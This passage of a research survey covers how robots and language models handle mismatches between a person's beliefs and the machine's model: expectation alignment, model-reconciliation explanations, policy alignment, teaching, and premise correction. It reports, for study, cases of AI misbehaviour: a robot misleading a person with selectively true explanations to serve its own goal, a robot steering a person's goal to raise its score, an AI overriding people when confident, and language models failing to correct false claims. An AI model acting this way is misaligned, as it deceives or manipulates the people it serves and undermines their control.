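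In fact, the robot can climb over the table, which takes three steps and scores 7. Her reward function is therefore misspecified, although it would be correct in the world she had in mind. An expectation-aligned robot would walk around the table, even though that route scores lower.

In this example, a reward function with a penalty of 100 for being on the table would give the right behavior in both her model and the real world. She left out the penalty only because she thought it unnecessary. A defender of reward learning could say that the penalty was always part of her true reward and that the robot should have inferred it.

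### When no single reward works in both worlds

Sreedharan and Mechergui reply that a true reward of this kind need not exist. Their Theorem 1 states that for some pairs of human and robot models, and some expectation sets, every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. They support this with an example in which the human must reward one set of states to get what she wants in her own model, and a different set to get it in the robot's. In each model, trying to reach the set meant for the other could make the robot accidentally enter states it should avoid.

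An example with two switches is enough to test the claim. The right switch lights a lamp and the left sets off an alarm, but the human believes the reverse. She wants the lamp on and no alarm. The robot presses one switch and the task ends. If the reward attaches to the presses, she must give the left switch more points than the right for the plan to work in her model, but fewer for it to work in reality, and no pair of numbers can do both.

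The difficulty disappears if she can attach the reward to the results. Giving one point for a lit lamp and minus one for an alarm produces the right behavior under either wiring. So the switch example proves the theorem only if the reward has to attach to actions. Sreedharan and Mechergui define reward on states in some places and on pairs of states and actions in others. The difference matters here because, with pairs, a state in which the robot can no longer act cannot be given a reward.

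The theorem also holds trivially when the human expects something impossible. If the bulb is dead, no policy will light the lamp, so every reward function is misspecified. This case doesn't support using expectations instead of rewards, because the robot can't meet the expectation either.

A slightly longer example avoids both problems. A robot has to pass through the kitchen and the garage, and it can enter either first. The human believes that the kitchen leads to the garage, where the robot stays permanently. In reality, the garage leads to the kitchen, and the robot stays there. Each step in the kitchen earns r_K and each step in the garage earns r_G, with γ = 0.9.

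| | Value of visiting one room only | Value of visiting both | Both rooms win if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's model | 10 r_G | r_K + 9 r_G | r_K > r_G |
| Real world | 10 r_K | r_G + 9 r_K | r_G > r_K |

The robot can meet the expectation in either world, but no choice of the state rewards r_K and r_G works in both. The designer could still solve this by adding a memory to the state that records whether the robot has been in both rooms, and rewarding the robot when it has. Sreedharan and Mechergui mention this technique as a way to express expectations about the order of events.

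A reward therefore fails under mismatch when it can't refer to the wanted outcome and has to favor the steps that lead there, because those steps depend on the dynamics. Sreedharan and Mechergui draw a broader conclusion, taking the theorem to rule out methods such as inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), which looks for one reward function behind both the environment a designer imagined and the one the robot meets. The theorem rules out such methods only for some tasks. For the robot and the dining table, inferring the missing penalty would have been enough.

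Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward suits all of them. Some tasks have no suitable reward even in a single environment. For example, on a grid where the state records only the robot's position, no reward makes "always move in the same direction" better than every policy that mixes directions. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds one reward for a finite list of environments or reports that there is none. Their theorem about multiple environments supports Sreedharan and Mechergui's point, but it isn't the same theorem. Abel and colleagues' tasks specify behavior, such as a set of acceptable policies, whereas an expectation can call for the left switch in one world and the right switch in another.

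### How the robot finds out what she expects

In practice, no one gives the robot the human's expectations directly. Sreedharan and Mechergui's algorithm infers them from the reward function and the human's internal model, which it assumes is known. (Methods like Reddy and colleagues' might supply that model.) The algorithm covers the common case in which the human has goal states that the robot must visit and forbidden states that it must avoid. It also assumes that she expects the robot to follow an optimal policy.

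Reading high rewards as goals and low ones as prohibitions would not work. People often reward intermediate steps as hints, and they leave out whatever they think is certain or impossible. The robot instead reasons about which policies her reward function would produce in her model:

1. It lists every state that no optimal policy in her model visits. All the forbidden states must be on this list, because she would not have accepted a reward function that she expected to lead to one.
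2. It lists every state that all optimal policies in her model visit. All her goal states must be on this list, for the same reason.
3. In its own model, it looks for a policy that visits everything on the goal list and avoids everything on the forbidden list. If there is one, the robot follows it and asks nothing.
4. Otherwise it finds the policy that violates these conditions least and asks her about the states where the violations occur. Conditions that she confirms become binding, and the robot drops the others and searches again.

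Each step is a linear program whose unknowns are the occupancy frequencies. For example, to test whether a state belongs on the forbidden list, the robot maximizes the time spent there among policies that achieve the best possible value. If that maximum is zero, the state goes on the list.

At the dining table, the forbidden list contains the tabletop and the corner by the window. The owner doesn't mind the robot going through the corner, but no optimal route does. The robot can get the cup by the usual way around, so it doesn't need to ask about either place. If a chair blocks that way, it may ask whether it can go past the window.

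The method sets strict limits on side effects but a low bar for success. A goal condition requires only that the frequency x(s) be above zero, so a policy that gets the cup once in a hundred attempts would satisfy it. The linear program as printed is weaker still, since it requires only that x(s) not be negative, and an implementation would need some positive minimum. The method also stops using the reward function once the robot has its lists, so it doesn't favor a quick route over a slow one. Prohibitions, by contrast, can be too strict. If the robot's wheels sometimes slip, it may have no policy that keeps its time on a forbidden square at exactly zero, and the algorithm would report failure where a person would accept a tiny risk.

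The robot also takes the human's answers as final. Suppose the woman steering the delivery cart says that it must stay out of the tunnel because she wrongly thinks the tunnel floods. The robot would obey, even though her underlying goal is to keep the parcel dry. An expectation can rest on a false belief just as a reward can, and the algorithm has no way to identify the beliefs behind an expectation.

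### Results on five grid worlds

Sreedharan and Mechergui tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid, each in four sizes with five random layouts per size. The simulated human always wanted the robot to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen squares, and her model of the grid differed slightly from the real one. For comparison, they ran a modified version of inverse reward design that can't ask questions. The table gives averages for the smallest and largest grids.

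| Grid | What the human gets wrong | Questions, smallest to largest | Expectations the baseline violated, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | Doesn't know of a moving walkway | 2.2 to 14.3 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| Obstacles | Where the obstacles are | 2.4 to 11.8 | 1.4 to 6.0 |
| Four rooms | Which doors the robot can use | 1.4 to 4.4 | 1.4 to 1.0 |
| Puddle | Where the bad terrain is | 3.0 to 2.4 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
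| Maze | Which paths are open | 1.7 to 7.5 | 1.0 to 1.4 |

The average number of questions was never more than about a fifth of the number of squares, and was at most 12 percent on the largest grids. The slowest setting took under four minutes. A second baseline, an earlier method for asking about side effects, solved none of the problems within its 30-minute limit.

The comparison with inverse reward design is weaker evidence than it looks. To save time, the researchers skipped the step in which the original method infers a probability for each possible reward function. Their version assigned a high reward to every state on the goal list and a negative reward to every state on the forbidden list, then maximized the total. A robot that does this will trade one condition against another, so violations are to be expected. A proper test of rewards against expectations would let a reward learner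 ask as many questions as the expectation-based method does.

Sreedharan and Mechergui's own method violated none of the human's expectations, because the robot had her exact model and the simulated answers were always right. If the robot had her model slightly wrong, a square she cares about could be missing from both lists, and the robot would never ask about it. An appendix relaxes the assumption of perfect planning by including in the lists any state that at least one fairly likely policy avoids or visits. This makes the lists longer and presumably means the robot asks more questions.

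### What she leaves out because it seems certain

The earlier paper *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) explains why the robot can't simply ask the human for a full list of what she wants. She may be unable to list something that she would recognize if the robot asked about it. Someone who asks for tea will never add that it should contain water, because she can't imagine making it any other way, but she can answer at once if the robot asks whether she would mind tea without water.

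In their example, the robot would make tea with the poor leaves within easy reach. The owner wants the good leaves and describes a plan to fetch a ladder, climb it and take them from the top of the cupboard. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can work out what the plan would have achieved in her model. Everything she wants must be among those results, though some are side effects, such as the ladder now standing by the cupboard. The robot decides what to ask about first by considering which results would explain the effort she was willing to make. If tea alone needs three steps, and both her plan and the shortest plan for good tea need six, her wanting good leaves would explain the extra three.

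The robot needs to match only the result of the human's plan, and its own plan may look nothing like the human's. On 25 standard planning problems, it needed no questions in 13, because it could achieve everything the human's plan would have achieved. It avoided few questions in Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle with few facts to ask about. In one Blocksworld problem it asked 6.4 questions on average, compared with the 7 needed to ask about everything.

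*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) studies another kind of omission. A tourist asks for a route to an art museum and expects to walk past the sights on the way. She doesn't mention them because she has never heard of the metro and thinks the sights are unavoidable. A robot that knows about the metro would send her that way, and she would miss them. Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every path to the goal passes through it, and assume her unstated goals are all bottlenecks in her model.

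Their robot needs only a set of models that includes hers. It collects the bottlenecks from all of them and asks first about those it can't reach, an order the researchers prove is optimal. On 8-by-8 grids, the robot asked 3.2 questions on average in three of the four test worlds, compared with 11.6 for a robot that asked about every bottleneck. In the remaining world, four connected rooms, the two robots asked the same number. Tulli and colleagues point out that a designer could include every possible model in the set. But then every state would be a bottleneck in some model, so the robot would have to treat them all as possible goals. The reduction in questions therefore depends on knowing something about what she believes. Nobody has yet tested the method with people.

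### Judging the robot's policy by her beliefs

In all this work the robot uses its own model to decide whether a plan will meet the human's expectations. Demski (2018), in *Policy Alignment*, goes further and proposes that the robot choose what looks best by the human's beliefs as well as her values. (He first called the idea policy approval.) Let P(s | a, e) be the probability of outcome s if the robot takes action a after seeing evidence e, and let U_H be the human's utility function, which plays the part of the reward. Slightly simplified, the two kinds of robot choose as follows:

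value learning: argmax over a of Σ_s P_R(s | a, e) U_H(s)

policy alignment: argmax over a of Σ_s P_H(s | a, e) U_H(s)

The only change is that the human's probabilities, P_H, replace the robot's, P_R. One attraction is that the robot doesn't have to separate the human's beliefs from her values, because her choices depend only on the two combined.

Demski's best example is a plan on which people and the AI sharply disagree, with no time to find out who is right. Suppose the plan is worth 100 if it works and −1,000 if it fails. The AI puts the chance of failure at 1 percent, which gives the plan an expected value of 89. The people affected put it at 50 percent, which gives −450. A value-learning AI goes ahead against their wishes, even if it has learned their values perfectly, while a policy-aligned AI holds back. Demski concedes that a good value learner might have set up safeguards earlier,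 since people want a say in big decisions. But if the case does arise, the people have no evidence that the AI's estimate is better than theirs, and an AI that overrides them whenever it is confident is safe only if its confidence is justified.

The obvious objection is that the robot will share the human's mistakes. In the comments on the post, one reader imagines an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but can't explain how it knows them. The reader argues that it should buy the ticket, even though its owner, who doesn't know what it knows, would rather it didn't. Demski answers that the owner's preference depends on whether she believes the AI is reliable about lottery tickets. If she does, she will approve of a policy of buying them whenever it is confident, and if she doesn't, she has no reason to want the ticket.

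In the delivery cart example, this answer depends heavily on how much the woman trusts traffic feeds. She is 95 percent sure that the bridge is open. The bridge route takes three minutes if she is right and ten if she is wrong, and the tunnel always takes six. A traffic feed reports that the bridge is closed. If she thinks such feeds are right 99 percent of the time, then her beliefs imply that the bridge is 84 percent likely to be closed and that the bridge route takes 8.9 minutes on average. The robot takes the tunnel with her approval, before she has seen the report. If she thinks the feeds are right only 70 percent of the time, her beliefs imply that the bridge is 11 percent likely to be closed and that the bridge route takes 3.8 minutes on average, so the robot drives to the bridge even though it knows the bridge is closed.

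So policy alignment corrects her mistakes about the world only if she trusts the right sources. Demski thinks much of this worry goes away because people can eventually learn almost anything and may trust some algorithms more than themselves. He also accepts that human beliefs are probably incoherent, so the robot has to decide which to treat as real beliefs and which as errors of reasoning. Value learning has the same problem with human values.

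The lottery reader also worries about persuasion. If the robot can win approval for a plan by explaining it, it could change the human's beliefs to suit itself, with a misleading explanation as well as an honest one. Another reader would let the robot plan with its own beliefs but have it ask for clarification when its choice differs too much from what policy alignment would recommend. The cart would then plan to use the tunnel and check with her before turning.

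## The view that the robot should correct the human's beliefs

The woman steering the delivery cart would have no reason to turn back toward the bridge if she knew it was closed, and the robot could tell her. On this view, the robot helps best by removing the mismatch, whether it explains, warns, or lets the person learn from experience. Once she and the robot agree about the world, her choices become good evidence of her goals again, and the standard assistance game applies. She also keeps what she has learned when the robot isn't there. By contrast, a driver whose car works around her fear of the fast lane gets a better trip but may never lose the fear.

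### Finding the shortest sufficient explanation

One relevant fact may not be enough. Suppose the cart can reach the house by four routes, and the woman is wrong about three of them:

| Route | What she believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 3 minutes | Closed |
| Ferry | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Tunnel | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Hill road | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |

The robot plans to take the tunnel. If it tells the human only that the bridge is closed, she will want the ferry. If it also tells her that the ferry is slow today, the tunnel becomes the best route given her beliefs. It doesn't need to mention the hill road, because the tunnel is faster whether the hill road takes 8 minutes or 12.

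Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call the search for such a set of facts the model reconciliation problem. Their models list what must be true before each action and what the action changes, along with its cost. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and let C*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan π* is the cheapest in its own model. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns the human's model into a new one, M′, and each correction must bring her model closer to the robot's. The explanation is complete if

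C(π*, M′) = C*(M′)

This means no other plan looks better to her after the corrections. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that achieves this, such as the two facts about the bridge and the ferry.

A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its body before driving. Tucking the arm also lowers the body, so to move a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks, drives and puts it down. Its operator knows nothing about these requirements and sees no reason for the tucking. Telling her that Fetch can drive only with its arm tucked is enough to satisfy her. But if she later hears that its body must be low too, she will expect a separate crouching step, and the plan will look wrong again. The robot can avoid this by telling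 her at the start that driving requires a lowered body and that tucking lowers it. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation monotonic, because no further true correction can undo it.

Finding the smallest explanation can take a long time. The algorithm starts from the human's model, adds corrections, and checks after each one whether the robot's plan has become optimal in the corrected model. Ten differences between the models allow 1,024 combinations of corrections. On four Blocksworld problems, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. The share of differences the robot had to explain also varied. In Blocksworld, two or three corrections out of ten were enough, but in a delivery-planning problem with five differences, the robot had to explain four or all five.

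The method also assumes that the robot knows the human's model and that the human can plan as well as the robot. Even then, there may be more than one smallest explanation. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory.

### What people make of the explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in a mock search-and-rescue mission, reported in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, an empirical follow-up to the earlier paper with the same main title. A robot inside a damaged building knows which paths rubble has blocked, while its supervisor outside has an old map. In the first experiment, people played the robot and justified a route by marking corrections on a teammate's map. The twelve people whose explanations only had to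 be convincing tended to mark every difference between the maps. Another ten, asked to use as little information as possible, mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the supervisor and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for asking for an explanation. Players who asked usually judged the route correctly, and most said their trust in the robot grew. But the reported success rates cover only players who asked, so they don't show how well people would have done without an explanation.

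The experiment also shows what the robot gives up if it avoids explaining. It could instead follow the route that looked best on the supervisor's map, or compromise between the two:

| Robot's choice | Average number of corrections | Average cost of the route |
|---|---|---|
| Its own best route | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| A compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| The route the human expects | 0 | 16 |

These averages come from different sets of games, so the comparison is rough. Conforming also still took some of the supervisor's attention. Players paid for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the penalties for mistakes and the effort of checking a route.

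### If the robot is wrong, or wants to mislead

Every correction in this scheme moves the human toward the robot's model, which is a mistake if she is right. How likely that is depends on what they disagree about. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, distinguish corrections to a person's idea of the robot from corrections to the task model she uses to choose her own actions. The Fetch robot probably knows more than its operator about its own arm, but a cart has no such advantage when the disagreement is about a bridge that the human can see from her window.

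Explaining at least gives the human a chance to object. If the robot says the bridge is closed and she has just watched a crew reopen it, she can say so. Chakraborti and colleagues allow in principle for the human to dispute an explanation and change the robot's model instead, but their algorithm covers only the case where she accepts the explanation.

The robot can also be right about the world but wrong about what she believes. Zahedi and colleagues point out that the methods they surveyed for correcting a person's model of a task assume the robot has estimated that model accurately. If the robot wrongly thinks she has heard about the ferry, it will mention only the bridge, and she will set off for the ferry.

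A worse danger is that a robot able to change beliefs may do so for its own ends. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the robot's model, and they acknowledge that without this restriction a planner could give explanations that are false by its own model. True statements can mislead too. Suppose the woman also wrongly believed that the tunnel took 15 minutes, and the robot wanted to use the hill road to save its battery. It could tell her the truth about the bridge, the ferry and the hill, keep quiet about the tunnel, and get her approval for the slower route. The formal definition rules this out by requiring the plan to be the best in the robot's own model, but this protects her only if the robot judges plans by her criteria. The monotonic standard is another check, because the robot's explanation would no longer justify the hill road once she learned the truth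 about the tunnel.

### Teaching through experience

Some beliefs are hard to correct in words. A person can hear that a robot arm pulls to the left and still not know how far to compensate. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies a robot that teaches by changing what a person experiences. It treats the person's internal model as a system that changes over time according to its own dynamics. The robot first estimates how she learns, then chooses actions to speed up her learning.

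Let m_t be her internal model at step t, x_t the state of the world and a_t her action. A learning rule f, with adjustable parameters φ, gives her next internal model from her starting point and everything that has happened since. The robot has to

maximize over φ and m_0: Σ_t log P(a_t | x_t; m_t), subject to m_{t+1} = f_φ(m_0, x_0 … x_{t+1}, a_0 … a_t)

The robot never observes m_t, the human's internal model at time t. It looks for a starting belief and a learning rule that together make her actions likely, assuming she acts nearly optimally given her beliefs at the time. Reddy and colleagues made the same assumption but held the internal model fixed.

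Solved directly, this problem is intractable. Her best policy changes whenever her beliefs do, so the robot would have to solve a new planning problem at every step for every learning rule it tried. Tian and colleagues simplify the world to a linear one with a quadratic reward:

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B a_t, reward = −xᵀQx − aᵀRa

The matrices A and B describe how the world moves and responds to her commands. Q sets the penalty for being away from the target, and R sets the penalty for effort. Here, her best action is a matrix times the current state, and standard methods find that matrix quickly. The Boltzmann formula then becomes a bell curve around the best action. The robot can therefore calculate how a small change in her beliefs would alter her behavior, and use this to train a neural network to serve as f. However, her internal model can contain little more than a few numbers, such as how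 strongly she thinks the arm responds.

To teach the human, the robot treats her beliefs as part of the state when it plans. It gets less reward the larger the squared error in her internal model and the more it changes her commands. In simulations, this robot corrected people's beliefs faster than unaided practice did, and about as fast as a robot that knew their exact learning rule.

In the study with real people, 12 volunteers first practiced steering a robot arm with hand gestures to give the researchers data on how people learn. Ten others then guided the arm around four targets. The arm had a built-in sideways bias, and each participant faced one bias with the robot teaching them and a different bias without teaching. With teaching, their commands were significantly closer to the best ones (F(1, 19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). But participants did not feel they performed better (p = 0.689)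 or understood the arm better (p = 0.299), perhaps because they spent so little time with it. The researchers measured performance while the robot was still adjusting the commands and did not later test participants on the unaided arm, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement would last.

The robot taught mainly by exaggerating the bias at the start. To see why this can work, suppose an arm drifts 1 cm to the left at each step, and a person who initially expects no drift revises her expectation by a third of each surprise. With ordinary practice, she expects a drift of 0.33 cm after one step and 0.56 cm after two, and she takes six steps to pass 0.9 cm. If the robot makes the arm drift 3 cm on the first step and 1 cm on each step after that, she expects 1 cm from the second step on.

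The same example shows how such teaching can go wrong. If she actually revises by two thirds of each surprise, the exaggerated step leaves her expecting a drift of 2 cm, and her error is as large as it was before the lesson. Tian and colleagues also warn that if a person has some other bias, such as planning only a short way ahead, the learned model will represent that bias as a belief about the arm, and the robot may influence the person in ways nobody intended.

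The method can also change what people want. In another simulation, a person was trying to put an object in a tray that she didn't realize was full. The robot steered toward an empty tray until she adopted that as her goal. It hadn't been instructed to change her mind, but did so because this improved its score on the task. Tian and colleagues assume in these tests that the robot knows which goal is best. That is reasonable when a tray is full, but the mathematics doesn't restrict the method to such cases.

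### Reminding someone who has forgotten

A person may also hold a false belief because she has forgotten something she once knew. In *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025), a simulated user starts in a hallway, and an object in a side room shows which of two exits is correct. She can look at the object, but at every later step she forgets each stored sighting with probability d. She forms her beliefs by Bayes' rule from whatever she still remembers, and acts nearly optimally on them. Her behavior can look irrational to someone who remembers what she saw.

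Different values of d produce recognizably different behavior. A user who never forgets looks once and goes to the right exit. At d = 0.4 she stays to look several times, and at d = 0.7 she sometimes goes back to check. At d = 1 she guesses without looking.

The assistant watches these habits to infer both how forgetful she is and what she currently remembers. It keeps several guesses about d and, for each one, a set of possible memories. After each of her actions, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that action was likely. The average error in its estimate of d fell by 90 percent within 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100. For a while, the assistant could not tell a user with d = 0.4 from one with d = 0.6, since they often behave alike.

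The assistant can then do nothing, remind her of what she saw, or tell her which way to go. A reminder carries a small penalty and a direction a larger one, to account for her attention and the computing involved. The assistant maximizes the task reward minus this penalty. Suppose the right exit is worth 0.8, the penalty for a reminder is 0.1, and a user who has forgotten guesses correctly half the time. A reminder adds 0.4 to the expected task reward if she has forgotten and nothing if she hasn't, so it is worth giving when the chance that she has forgotten is above 25 percent. Two steps after a single sighting, that chance is 19 percent for a user with d = 0.1 and 64 percent for one with d = 0.4.

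The trained assistant behaved in roughly this way. It rarely interrupted users with d up to 0.3, gave many more hints between 0.4 and 0.8, and relied more on direct instructions from 0.9 upward. These results depend on how Zhu and colleagues designed the user, who follows an instruction only when she is unsure what to do. She also always believes a reminder, whereas a real person might distrust a correct one. The assistant knows the true state of the world, but a real assistant might not, and so might give a false reminder.

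### Speaking up only when the belief matters

In *MindHelper*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) propose that a robot should step in only when a false belief or an unstated goal blocks what a person is trying to do. A household robot that corrected every false belief would be exhausting to live with. In their example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot stays silent until he looks for the apple and can't find it, then fetches it from the refrigerator and hands it to him. This helps David and also shows him that his belief was wrong.

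Their system, MindClaw, keeps one record of where things are and another of where each person thinks they are. In simulated homes, it intervened at the right time in about 36 percent of the episodes that called for help, and stayed silent in 99.9 percent of those that didn't. It completed the task in 14 percent. General-purpose models given the same scenes directly scored at most 12 percent for timely help and 4 percent for completed tasks. Many of these models hardly ever intervened, so their scores for silence were nearly perfect. When Zhang and colleagues removed MindClaw's record of people's beliefs, it completed no tasks.

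Waiting until a false belief causes trouble is fine for David, who loses a few seconds, but the woman with the cart has wasted four minutes by the time she is stopped at the closed bridge. If a warning takes ten seconds of her time, it is worth giving whenever the chance that she would otherwise drive to the bridge is above 1 in 24. A robot that compares the time a warning takes with the time it is likely to save would often correct a belief before it caused trouble, and would still leave most harmless mistakes alone.

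### Whether language models correct their users

Language-model assistants face this choice whenever a request contains a false premise. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, both alone and as part of a routine task with a background, a required output and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments. The table shows five of the models.

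| Model | Corrected the claim alone | Corrected it within a task | Share of corrections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

Ignorance can't explain the losses, because the last column counts only claims that the same model had corrected when they appeared alone. Chen and colleagues examined Qwen3.5-9B's internal activity and found that it processed the false words almost identically in both settings. When they added a "correction direction" to that activity, the model corrected 58.2 percent of the claims it had previously gone along with, up from 0.

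The instruction against unrequested comments makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that kept quiet was partly following it. The researchers also prepared up to ten versions of the task for each claim, and the median number needed before a model complied ranged from one to four, so the rates may overstate how often models would leave a single request uncorrected. Still, the large differences between models suggest that a model can follow instructions without staying silent.

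A correction also has to be clear enough for the user to notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, using 2,685 false statements. Each prompt came from an imaginary student seeking study material or a professor seeking papers, and mentioned a false statement as something to read about. The models pushed back in 65.3 percent of their replies. Typically, fewer than half of those replies said outright that the statement was wrong, and many hedged, for example by calling it an oversimplification. In 29.4 percent of all replies, the models mixed pushback with praise or agreement, usually putting the agreement first. They also pushed back less when the prompt attributed the error to a textbook rather than a friend. A further study with 300 people found that they could still read replies containing a correction as neutral or even as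 agreement.

Results in other tests varied widely with the model and the question. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model answered 69.1 percent of 110 questions with false premises as if the premises were true. Zhu, Chen and colleagues report in *Cancer-Myth* that models often miss false assumptions in cancer patients' questions, even though their answers are generally accurate. Arena, which publishes comparisons of AI models, tested 88 model configurations on a benchmark of nonsensical questions and reports that they clearly rejected between 2 and 91 percent of them. Nonsense is probably easier to reject than a plausible mistake, so even the top-scoring model may correct fewer than 91 percent of ordinary false beliefs.

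Training assistants to correct people more often risks unjustified corrections, because most questions contain no false premise. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) argues that many benchmarks contain far more false premises than real conversations do, and finds that unreliable premise-checking makes answers to ordinary questions worse. Suppose 50 questions in 1,000 rest on a false premise, and an assistant catches 90 percent of them but also objects to 5 percent of the other 950. It will make 45 justified corrections and about 48 unjustified ones.

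Such a high rate of false alarms is avoidable. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tested models that hold conversations about images and found that they wrongly corrected only about 1 percent of true premises on average. At that rate, the assistant in the example would make about 10 unjustified corrections, and more than four in five of its corrections would be right.

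## Can mistaken beliefs be told apart from goals by watching behavior?

A robot can't correct a person's false belief, or infer her goal despite it, unless it knows she holds that belief. Usually it can observe only her behavior, which depends on her beliefs and goals together.

### Two explanations for the same presses

The human at the drinks machine wants coffee but has the two buttons reversed, so she usually presses left and gets tea. Suppose the robot no longer takes for granted that she knows the wiring. It allows a 10 percent chance that she has the buttons reversed, whichever drink she wants, and starts with equal odds on tea and coffee. With β at 2, as before, it has four explanations to weigh:

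| Explanation | Probability before any press | Chance that she presses left |
|---|---|---|
| Wants tea, knows the wiring | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Wants coffee, has the buttons reversed | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Wants coffee, knows the wiring | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Wants tea, has the buttons reversed | 0.05 | 0.12 |

As she keeps pressing left, the two explanations that predict right presses fade away. The other two predict every press equally well, so the odds between them stay at 9 to 1. Let L be the probability that she is aiming for the left button. Then

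P(coffee) = 0.1 × L + 0.9 × (1 − L)

The probability of coffee is 0.20 after one press of left, 0.11 after two and 0.10 after three. It will still be 0.10 after a thousand. That limit comes entirely from what the robot assumed at the start. If it had started by assuming coffee was four times as likely as tea, the limit would be 0.31.

Allowing for the mistake still helps. The robot will wrongly bring her tea, but it assigns a 10 percent chance to being wrong. If the right drink is worth 1, asking her which she wants is worthwhile as long as it lowers the payoff by less than 0.1. A robot that assumed she knew the wiring would have almost no reason to ask.

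Now suppose the robot hears her say that she is getting a coffee, and then watches her press left. Only her belief is in doubt, and the odds that she has the buttons reversed rise by a factor of about 7.4 with each left press. The probability of a reversal goes from 0.10 to 0.45 after one press, 0.86 after two and 0.98 after three. If she presses left the next day without saying what she wants, the robot assigns a probability of 0.86 to her wanting coffee. Reddy and colleagues' training tasks with known goals work the same way. The method assumes that her belief is unchanged the next day, so she must have learned nothing from the tea that came out.

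### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

The drinks machine is an example of a general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain a person's behavior with a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes her false beliefs, biases and lapses. They assume the observer already knows the environment perfectly and knows what she would do in every state, so watching her longer would add nothing.

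Even this observer provably can't rule out any reward function. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the policy regardless. Combined with an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, this implies that whatever policy the robot follows, some reward function that fits the human's behavior would make the robot's loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

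A planner that ignores the reward looks contrived, and the usual remedy for contrived explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the object in question. Any planner and reward that explain her behavior must together contain enough information to reproduce her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than that:

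| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Follows her actual policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does, and always errs |

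The other result is a bigger problem for a robot that is trying to help. Negating the correct reward and changing the correct planner to pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives leaves the behavior the same, because the two changes cancel. The resulting program is only slightly longer, so a robot can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

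The reversed buttons have the same structure. Having the wiring backward has the same effect on this machine as knowing the wiring and choosing the worse button. Choosing the simpler explanation would even favor the wrong answer, since "she knows the wiring" is a little shorter than "she knows the wiring but has the buttons reversed".

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how irrational she is in every situation. For example, people's willingness to pay for goods shifts when they have just seen an irrelevant number, and a full account would have to explain why the shift seems larger for chocolate than for wine. Their results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is a single symbol. But the problem of opposite goals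 remains in any language that can reverse a sign with a short piece of code.

Assuming that the person plans perfectly, but with a mistaken model of the world, rules out very few goals unless the designer also limits what she might believe. For any goal that prefers at least one state to another, she could believe that whatever she does leads to the best state and that anything else would have led to the worst. Her behavior would then be optimal for that goal.

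Such limits are examples of what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want, or what counts as a mistake, that nobody could derive from behavior alone. People often agree when they judge one another's goals and errors, so they must share many of these assumptions.

A single action can fit opposite goals when the observer doesn't know what the person believes. For example, a poker player called Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let her opponent, Bob, beat her. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think, given the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Watching her play when she has seen Bob's cards would help, because the observer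 would then know what she believes. Looking inside her head might also help, by showing whether she was working out the odds or reading Bob's manner, but only if the observer could interpret the brain activity.

### Learning people's errors from data

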